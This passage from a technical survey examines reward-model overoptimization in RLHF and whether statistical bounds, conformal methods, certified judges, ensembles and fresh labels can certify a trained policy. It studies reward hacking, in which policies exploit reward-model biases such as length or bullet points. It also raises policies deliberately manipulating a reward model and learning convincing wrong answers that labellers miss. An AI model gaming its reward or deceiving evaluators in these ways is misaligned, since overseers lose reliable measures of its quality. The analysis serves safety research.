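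The theorem limits how much a policy can gain but not how badly it can do. If a developer reversed the sign of every score, the policy would choose the worst responses available, and the inequality would still hold. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the limit is achievable up to a constant factor. Their proof applies only to a particular choice of comparisons and starting policy, with a reward model that calculates the exact average reward of each response given the data, so it does not guarantee the same result for a trained network.

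The theoretical model also differs from the experiment that supports it. In the model, comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas a neural network learns from similar responses. Every response in the test was new, so there could have been no gain if the theorem applied literally. Aouad and colleagues treat $p$ as a rough measure of how well preferences carry over between prompts. The model also assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but in the four prompts they examined, low scores were more spread out than high ones. The experiments therefore support the shape of the law more than the reasoning behind it.

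### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with known preferences. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this. If this were generally true, developers could use held-out loss to predict how robust a reward model will be. But their reward models shared one architecture and one source of labels, and studies of more varied reward models give mixed results.

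The most encouraging evidence comes from best-of-$n$. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. They scored 113 reward models on it and used each to select the best of 16 responses on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and average performance on the seven tests was 0.87. However, best-of-16 is light optimization, at only 1.84 nats.

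The relation was much weaker when they trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with poor benchmark scores tended to give worse policies. But those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies, as long as they were built from the same family of language models as the policy and trained on similar prompts. When they weren't, the policies were significantly worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

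#### Accurate but slow teachers

Reinforcement learning depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a policy is likely to write. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of them, the policy gets almost no training signal. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly.

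To test this, Razin and colleagues squeezed the gold model's scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but had low variance, and a policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that misordered about a third of the policy's own responses. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relation depends on which reward models are compared. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the gold reward levels off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

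Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors are harmless or even useful. If a reward model scores a bad response below the policy's current average, training will usually make that response rarer, even if the reward model ranks it above a better one. Scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up learning, because the policy may otherwise get stuck on a common mediocre response before it samples a rarer excellent one.

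They used this to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes that are probably harmless, and tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark of individual users' preferences had a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks did.

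#### Equal scores, opposite results

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of benchmarks missing an important difference between reward models. It compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write a justification before choosing a response. They had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's test performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

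The justifications may explain the difference. Another language model was used to check how often a correct choice came with a justification that didn't match a reference explanation, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it had bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
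| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model that gives higher scores to bullet points can judge most existing responses correctly and still train a policy to write only bullet points. Two reward models are too few to establish that this kind of bias caused the collapse. However, Lai and colleagues also trained reward models to give correct reasons as well as correct choices, and these produced better policies.

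Even without an explanation, the comparison is a serious problem for certification, because held-out bounds computed from these benchmarks would be valid and almost identical for the two reward models.

### Harmless rewording

Altering the inputs can also take a reward model away from familiar data, even without optimization. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting quotation marks around it, or renaming variables in code. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, and some fell below chance on certain alterations.

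In the original benchmark's mathematics examples, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to rely partly on the box. A held-out bound computed from the original examples would have put its error at no more than around 5%, which would have been correct for solutions in the original formats. The coverage bound could not have helped, because the original data contained no correct answers under a heading.

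The original ranking of reward models was also unreliable. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. Some alterations barely changed how models ranked responses but drastically changed the scores, which could disrupt reinforcement learning.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, suggest a related weakness. A reward model learns to separate good responses from bad ones, and it may do this without taking enough account of the prompt. Rewording the prompt can also change the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests reward models that score robot behaviour from images and counts how often the same behaviour gets contradictory scores when only the wording of the goal changes.

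Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary conversations, the alterations then lowered accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. The training also helped with alterations other than paraphrases. When they used the model to choose the best of 64 responses, its choices were usually better than a standard reward model's. But accuracy on the unaltered conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%, so the less robust model would have scored higher on the standard benchmark.

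### Reusing a reward model for a new policy

A reward model may work well for the policy that trained alongside it but fail for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023, first presented in 2022), using simulated tasks whose true reward was known. They trained a reward model on comparisons of a policy's behaviour as that policy improved, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

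In the HalfCheetah simulation, the first policy's total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons held fixed. With more training, the first policy ran better, but new policies trained on its learned reward did worse. This is probably because a policy that learns quickly soon produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain few examples of the bad and middling behaviour that a new policy must go through as it learns.

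In a simpler task that shows the mechanism, an agent can move between two rooms and earns a reward for staying in one of them. The first policy rarely visits the other room, so the learned reward there is largely arbitrary and sometimes very high. A new policy may then go to the wrong room and stay there. With a single learned reward, many new policies did much worse than the original, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five learned rewards, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the five networks rarely made the same mistake in the same place. McKinney and colleagues caution that these tasks are simple and that averaging may not solve the problem at a larger scale.

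*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for a method that uses human feedback to correct a hand-written reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic, blood glucose and a pandemic. But performance in the glucose simulation deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward correction. A good result is therefore evidence about the policy and amount of training tested, and a developer who changes either needs to test again.

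### Gradual decline and the worst case

In the gold-reward experiments, the gold reward declines far more slowly than the worst case allows. Between 1,000 and 60,000 samples, the KL divergence and the harmful term in Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ formula, $\beta d^2$, both rise by a factor of 1.7. Over the same range, the coverage coefficient (from 22 to 173) and Huang and colleagues' worst-case regret, which grows like $\sqrt n$, both rise by a factor of 7.7. The best-of-$n$ formula is closer to the change-of-measure bound for light-tailed errors, which allows the average error to grow in proportion to the KL divergence. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' evidence that reward models' scores have light tails.

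Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would never make the gold reward fall, so the errors are not simple noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to features such as length, which may correlate with quality in the training data but stop doing so when a policy takes them to extremes.

How reinforcement learning works may also explain why rare exploits do less damage than they could. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyze, training reinforces a response in proportion to its current probability. If two responses have the same advantage over the average, then all else equal, one that starts at one in a million takes about 100,000 times as long to become common as one that starts at one in ten. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses have a negligible effect over a fixed training time. This limits which policies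 training finds, while Kwa and colleagues' theorem about heavy tails concerns which policies exist. But the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In a real network, rewarding one response also makes similar ones more likely, so a policy might reach a rare exploit through a series of more common responses.

Because the curves are regular, a developer who has measured the gold reward for several reward models can estimate where it will peak for another model from the same family under the same kind of optimization. But the estimate has no proven probability of being right, and the reward model's accuracy did not predict the collapse that Lai and colleagues observed. The curves also show averages over prompts, so a policy could follow the predicted curve exactly while giving a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000.

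The gold reward may make the results look better than they are. Reward models tend to resemble one another, so the trained model and the gold model may both give high scores to responses that people would dislike. Such mistakes don't appear as overoptimization in these experiments. Gao and colleagues also advise against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expect the pattern may break down for a policy that can.

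## Can new labels or further assumptions restore a guarantee?

A developer can finish the optimization and then ask people to judge a random sample of the final policy's responses, instead of predicting how the reward model's errors will grow. For verifiable rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that such a test needs no complexity penalty when the policy was fixed beforehand, even if the test prompts come from a different source than the training prompts.

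They tested each of their four students on the other three domains. All twelve lower limits on accuracy were non-vacuous, and nine were above the pretrained model's accuracy. In the worst case, the limit for the database student on mathematics was 4 points below the pretrained model's accuracy. A program graded every answer, so these tests needed no human labels.

### What fresh labels cost

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of labels gives

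$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

for a margin of $\varepsilon$. For rare failures, the limit after $m$ responses without a failure is again about $\ln(1/\delta)/m$.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| An average with a margin of 5 points | 600 |
| An average with a margin of 3 points | 1,700 |
| An average with a margin of 1 point | 15,000 |
| A failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no failures |
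| A failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, with no failures |

The theorem from Zhu and colleagues requires slightly more labels because it accounts separately for the chance of sampling easy prompts and the chance of sampling lucky responses. Even with unlimited responses per prompt, it requires about 2,050 prompts to reach a margin of 3 points. When people do the grading, collecting one response to each of 1,700 prompts is cheaper, since each prompt and its response then form a single independent draw.

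The developer also has to decide which responses people should compare. Comparing the final policy's responses with the starting policy's is usually more informative than measuring the reward model's pairwise error on pairs of responses from the final policy. Two responses from the same optimized policy may be close in quality, and labels are least reliable on close comparisons. If people prefer the final policy in 60% of 1,700 comparisons, its true win rate is at least 57% at 95% confidence. This certifies the policy but not the reward model, because the result would be just as valid if the reward model's scores had been random.

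A test for rare failures is also harder to pass than the table suggests. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit the developer wants to establish. The chance of finding no failures in 30,000 responses is then only 22%. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, it is 74%. A developer who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 47,000 labels.

### Training after the test

The certificate covers one policy. If training continues, the policy changes, and the old labels describe responses the new policy may no longer write. Suppose a developer has shown that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Once the KL divergence from the certified policy reaches 0.01 nats, the rate could be as high as 0.4%. At 0.1 nats it could be 2.3%, and at 1 nat it could be 16%. These are worst cases, but further optimization against the same reward model favours the failures that the reward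 model scores highly.

Testing again after each stage of training avoids this problem but requires many more labels. With 20 independent tests at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 64%. To have 95% confidence in all of them, the developer can limit each test's chance of error to 0.25%. A margin of 3 percentage points then takes 3,300 labels per test, or about 67,000 in total. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in every test would take 1.2 million labels in total.

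A strict limit on coverage lets one set of labels serve many policies. Best-of-4 sampling makes no response more than four times as common, so a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the starting policy guarantees a rate below 4 in 10,000 after selection. The same holds for any other policy with that limit. This approach needs many more labels when optimization is strong. To guarantee a rate of 1 in 10,000 for best-of-100, the developer must show a rate of 1 in a million for the starting policy, which takes 3 million labels, compared with 30,000 for testing the best-of-100 responses directly.

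### Reweighting old labels

The coverage bound weights each old example by $w$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and assumes the worst pattern of errors. A developer with held-out labels can drop that assumption and estimate the weighted pairwise error directly, a method called importance weighting.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a few comparisons carry most of the weight. As a rule of thumb, $m$ old labels are worth about $m$ divided by the average of $w^2$. For pairs of independent best-of-$n$ responses, that average is $(n^2/(2n-1))^2$.

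| $n$ | Fresh labels that 10,000 old labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,900 |
| 16 | 150 |
| 50 | 16 |
| 100 | 4 |

Reinforcement learning can be much worse. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier RLHF experiment in which the average ratio of a response's new probability to its old one exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. At such ratios, 10,000 old labels would be worth far less than one new label.

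#### Retraining the reward model

Ackermann and colleagues use importance weights to retrain the reward model on its original comparisons. They point out that a network that cannot represent human preferences perfectly must trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, training produces the best fit for that policy's responses, which may be a poor fit for an optimized policy's responses. They reweight the comparisons to seek the best fit for the current policy's responses.

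They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reweighted model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds that of the best available model by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak R + W C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss, $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $\mathfrak R$ is the Rademacher complexity of the differences in score. For pairs of best-of-$n$ responses, $W$ is $n^2$. Suppose $N$ is 100,000 and scores never differ by more than three points, so $C$ is 3.05. At 95% confidence, the second term alone reaches 0.94 at $n=6$. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is vacuous. Even a tight version would not limit the error itself, because nobody knows how well the best available model does on the new responses.

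The method did well in experiments and needed no new labels. When a 1-billion-parameter language model summarized Reddit posts, a gold reward model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning. However, to keep the importance weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as common then counted only about 1.1 times as much.

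The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy after each stage, and a separate comparison suggests that most of the gain came from this change. In single runs, standard training had a win rate of 59.6%, and moving the reference point without reweighting raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one round of reweighting and 71.7% with two. The experiments therefore support the training procedure more than the use of reweighting to correct for distribution shift.

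### Bounds from unlabelled responses

A developer can generate as many new responses as needed, so a bound that uses them without labels would be valuable. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues, which they developed further in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), states that every model $h$ in a class satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(h) \le R_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

$D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on new data and how often they disagree on old data. $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single model in the class can achieve. The proof compares $h$ with the model that achieves this sum, much as a surrogate bound compares a network with its surrogate.

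$D$ can be estimated from unlabelled data, at least for a simple class of models. For large networks, $D$ is likely to be close to 100%, because two networks can agree on nearly all the old pairs and disagree on nearly all the new ones. Finding $\lambda$ requires labels from the new source, and noisy preferences make $\lambda$ large anyway. If even a perfect reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels from each source, $\lambda$ is at least 50%, and the bound is vacuous even if the two sources are identical.

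The PAC-Bayes version that Germain and colleagues published in 2016, in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, replaces $\lambda$ with a weighted error. It draws two models independently from the posterior $Q$ and splits the average error into two parts:

$$R(Q) = \tfrac12 d(Q) + e(Q).$$

The disagreement $d(Q)$ is the probability that the two models give different answers, and the joint error $e(Q)$ is the probability that both are wrong. If a share $p$ of the models are wrong on some comparison, these probabilities are $2p(1-p)$ and $p^2$, so the right-hand side is $p(1-p)+p^2 = p$.

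The developer can measure disagreement on the new data without labels. One form of the bound limits the joint error on the new data to the coverage coefficient times the square root of the joint error on the old data, plus a term for responses the old policy could never have written. Suppose two draws are both wrong on 5% of old pairs and disagree on 10% of new ones. Without the extra term, the limit on the error rate is 35% for pairs of best-of-2 responses and a vacuous 56% for best-of-4.

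#### Searching for a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a single damaging alternative to the model $f$. They train a critic $c$ to agree with $f$ on old data and disagree with it on new data. Apart from an allowance for sampling, the bound is

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \le R_{\text{old}}(f) + \Pr_{\text{new}}[f \ne c] - \Pr_{\text{old}}[f \ne c].$$

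If $f$ has 15% error on old data, and the critic disagrees with $f$ on 5% of old examples and 20% of new ones, the limit is 30%.

The bound is valid only if disagreement with $f$ rises no more for the true labels than for the critic. Checking this would require new labels. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the condition holds "effectively 100% of the time" in practice. They restrict the critic to a simple function of the network's features, because an unrestricted critic could reverse every answer on the new data.

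Their high success rate comes from benchmarks where nobody had optimized the inputs against the model. Optimizing a policy against a reward model selects for responses that the reward model misjudges, so the true labels may contradict its choices unusually often. A strong critic may also recognize the optimized policy's responses, for example by their length, and reverse the reward model's choices on all of them. The bound would then be valid but vacuous. With a weaker critic, the bound is lower but the condition is more likely to fail.

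### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to attach a margin of error to each prediction. Suppose people have rated 999 responses that were not used in training, and the developer sorts the reward model's errors on them from smallest to largest. The error on another response from the same source is equally likely to fall at any place in this order, so it has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 900th error. This guarantee depends on the examples being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable.

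*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model whose margins vary by response and uses them to reduce the influence of uncertain scores during reinforcement learning. On the half of UltraFeedback responses it was most certain about, the model explained 79.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best other method. But these tests used data from the same source as the calibration examples and did not involve training a policy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during optimization may make the margins less reliable.

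The 90% guarantee is also an average over responses. In the example where 1% of responses are bad, the margins could miss the true rating of every bad response and still meet the guarantee.

#### Weighted margins

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. This assumption suits RLHF fairly well, because optimization changes which responses the policy writes but shouldn't change how people would judge a given response. The method weights each calibration example by $w$ when finding the margin.

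The weights also make the margin infinite when there is too little evidence about a response. With 10,000 calibration examples and a target of 90%, this happens for any response that optimization has made more than about 1,100 times as common as before. An infinite margin is valid, but it gives the developer no information about the responses that optimization has favoured most.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) separates the possible sources of failure. Inaccurate weights do little harm if the chance of error is about the same for every input. But if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, another term appears, which the paper calls "not estimable without test labels". In RLHF, the relation could change if different people judge the new responses.

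#### When the policy depends on the calibration

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) studies physical systems whose controllers change from one episode to the next. A threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, so to extend the guarantee to the next one, the paper assumes a limit on how much the change can alter the errors. For a reward model, such a limit would have to cover the effect of optimization, which is the quantity in question.

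*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) goes further by using calibration data to set a parameter that controls the policy itself. It proves a finite-sample guarantee even though the final policy depends on those data. The paper tests its methods on medical question answering, constrained active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecule experiments, moderate limits on risk sometimes improved optimization by avoiding tests of infeasible designs. This is a promising approach to distribution shift, but the guarantee concerns a loss that someone has to measure. In RLHF, a loss based on the learned reward would repeat the reward model's mistakes, so people would have to supply the labels.

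### Certified AI judges

A judge can have a low error rate if it can decline difficult cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates an AI judge that decides whether answers are correct. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the case to a person. The error rate among the judge's own verdicts is below a chosen limit, with a chosen level of confidence, provided future cases come from the same distribution as the labelled calibration cases.

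In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) do the same for pairwise comparisons. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average its preferences, so a judge that always favours the first response appears uncertain. To keep the error rate below 10%, they give each accepted calibration verdict a value of $-0.1$ if it is correct and $+0.9$ if it is wrong. They then choose the highest uncertainty threshold at which the sum is $-1$ or less.

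The method worked well in tests on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations, it cut the error rate of a 70-billion-parameter judge from 24.5% to 9.8%, but the judge gave no verdict on 46% of the comparisons. Average error rates across all judges and benchmarks were between 9.7% and 9.9%.

However, the theorem behind the method can't hold as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time regardless of how uncertain it seems. Every threshold then has a true error rate of 20%. But the ten most confident calibration verdicts have an 11% chance of all being correct. If they are, the sum is $-1$, and the method accepts some verdicts even though no threshold is safe. Searching through many thresholds makes this kind of lucky result more likely. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that the standard theory requires the loss to move in one direction as the threshold changes, and that this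 type of error rate does not.

A developer can restore the guarantee by listing 100 thresholds in advance and dividing the failure probability among them. With 1,000 accepted verdicts, the margin at 95% confidence is 6.2 points, so the observed error must be below 3.8% to guarantee a true error below 10%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses an imperfect judge to test another model. A small set of human labels is used to estimate how often the judge flags a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. These rates are then used to correct the results from a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. If the judge catches 90% of failures, raises false alarms on 5% of good responses and flags 12% of all responses, the true failure rate is $(0.12-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)$, or 8.2%. If the false-alarm rate were really 3%, the true failure rate would be 10.3%. The paper accounts for the uncertainty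 from the small human sample in a statistical test with a proved limit on false certification.

The table applies the four tests for a certificate to these methods.

| Method | Can someone compute it? | What does it cover? | Does it cover an optimized policy's responses? | Which error does it limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | The reward model in use | No, calibration uses the training distribution | Ratings outside the margins, on average |
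| Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain | Yes | The judge in use | Only with labels from that policy | Wrong verdicts among those given |
| Badshah and colleagues | Yes, after a repair | The judge in use | Only with labels from that policy | Disagreement with human choices, when the judge gives a verdict |
| Noisy but Valid | Yes | The model that the judge evaluates | Only with labels from that policy | The average failure rate |

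A certified judge's guarantee would not carry over to training if the judge were used as the reward model. The policy would learn to write responses the judge is confident about, whether or not that confidence is justified. Badshah and colleagues warn that strategic behaviour by models may weaken the guarantee.

### Pessimism and ensembles

Another approach is to make the optimization avoid responses with little data. Suppose response A has won 70% of 10,000 comparisons and response B has won all three of its comparisons. B has the higher estimated win rate. But at 95% confidence, B's true win rate could be as low as 37%, while A's is at least 69%. A pessimistic policy chooses A because its lower limit is higher.

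Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for a pessimistic policy. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The comparisons narrow the possible weights to a small region, and the pessimistic policy maximizes the lowest reward that any weights in the region allow. Its shortfall against a good policy is at most the size of the region multiplied by a measure of how poorly the data cover the good policy. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, not every policy that optimization might find. They also show that a policy trained on the best single estimate of the weights can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds.

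Ye and colleagues drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and allow preferences that go in circles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They look for a policy that does well against any competitor. If the class contains $M$ possible preference functions, including the true one, and there are $n$ comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)\,C}{n}},$$

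where $C$ is a coverage coefficient for the best policy and its possible competitors. With 100,000 comparisons, $2^{1000}$ candidates and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.47 even if $C$ is 1. Without a KL penalty, the largest possible shortfall is 0.5, so the bound becomes vacuous when $C$ exceeds about 1.12.

Ye and colleagues doubt that coverage is good enough in practice. They found an average KL divergence of 456 nats between instruction-tuned Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion weights, and conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes". But it need not be that large. The coefficient measures how far preference errors can grow within the chosen class, and a model that has learned general features may predict preferences accurately on unfamiliar text. Nobody can check this from the old comparisons alone.

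*PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) states the required condition explicitly, in a setting outside language models. It subtracts a learned allowance for error from each observed reward, then proves a PAC-Bayes bound on the policy's true reward. The proof requires the reduced reward to be a lower bound on the true reward throughout the data used to learn the policy. For a reward model under optimization, proving that condition would take most of the effort.

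#### What an ensemble can detect

Developers often estimate a neural reward model's uncertainty by training several models and comparing their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: average them, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested the two pessimistic rules in experiments that used a gold reward model. Both rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling. They reduced it in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) was less favourable. It found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when only fine-tuning differed. Even with separate pretraining, the policy could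 exploit mistakes that all the members shared.

The formula from Germain and colleagues explains this limit. An ensemble can be used to measure disagreement, $d(Q)$, but not joint error, $e(Q)$. If five reward models all score a bad response 0.9 because it has bullet points, the average and the lowest score are both 0.9 and the variance is zero. Optimizing against the lowest score removes the mistakes that only some members make but leaves the shared ones, so an ensemble can be useful in practice without providing a guarantee.

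### Collecting preferences during training

If old comparisons do not cover the new responses, the developer can collect more as the policy changes. Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of this procedure. In each round, they fit a preference model to all the comparisons so far and find the best policy according to it. They also choose a second policy whose comparisons with the first are as uncertain as possible. People compare responses from the two policies, and the results go into the next round.

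The proof uses the eluder coefficient $d$, which limits how often new responses can surprise a model that fits all the earlier data. If $d$ is finite, the uncertainty cannot stay high in every round. After $T \ge 2d$ rounds with

$$m = \frac{18\,T\ln(2TM/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons each, at least one round's policy has a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

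This removes the need for the original data to cover a good policy, but it requires a very large number of new comparisons. Suppose $d$ is 10, so there are 20 rounds. For a shortfall of 0.1 with $2^{1000}$ candidates, each round needs about 25 million comparisons, or about 500 million in total. Even with 1,000 candidates, the total is nearly 10 million. The theorem also doesn't identify the successful round, so Ye and colleagues choose among the policies with a validation set, which again requires fresh labels.

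In practice, far fewer comparisons can bring large improvements. Ye and colleagues ran three rounds with a 7-billion-weight model, using a preference model in place of people and best-of-4 sampling in place of the ideal second policy. The resulting policy won 78% of comparisons against one trained on a fixed dataset, as judged by the preference model that had supplied the labels. On a separate benchmark judged by GPT-4, its win rate against GPT-4 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the fixed-data policy. Some of this gain may have come from additional labels, since finding the best of four responses takes three comparisons and the fixed dataset had only one per prompt.

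### When the labels are wrong

All these methods treat some set of labels as correct. Importance weighting reuses them, conformal prediction attaches margins to them, and collecting more preferences adds labels from people who may make the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues note that labellers can err "due to limited time, attention, or care".

The simple correction for label noise requires labelling mistakes that are independent of the reward model's. Without that assumption, a weaker limit still holds for pairwise comparisons:

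$$\Pr[\text{model} \ne \text{truth}] \le \Pr[\text{model} \ne \text{label}] + \Pr[\text{label} \ne \text{truth}].$$

Fresh labels can limit how often the reward model disagrees with the labels. If that limit is 20% and 15% of the labels are wrong, the limit on true error is 35%. More labels of the same kind reduce sampling error but leave the 15% unchanged. Measuring the share of wrong labels requires a more trustworthy source, such as experts with more time or problems with known answers.

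The second term can also grow during optimization. A policy trained on people's approval may learn to write wrong answers that sound convincing, so labellers who noticed most of the starting policy's failures could miss many of the final policy's. If they notice only one failure in ten, 30,000 responses without a recorded failure show that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. A developer could estimate how many failures labellers miss by planting known ones among the responses, but the estimate would apply to the policy's own failures only if those were as easy to notice as the planted ones.
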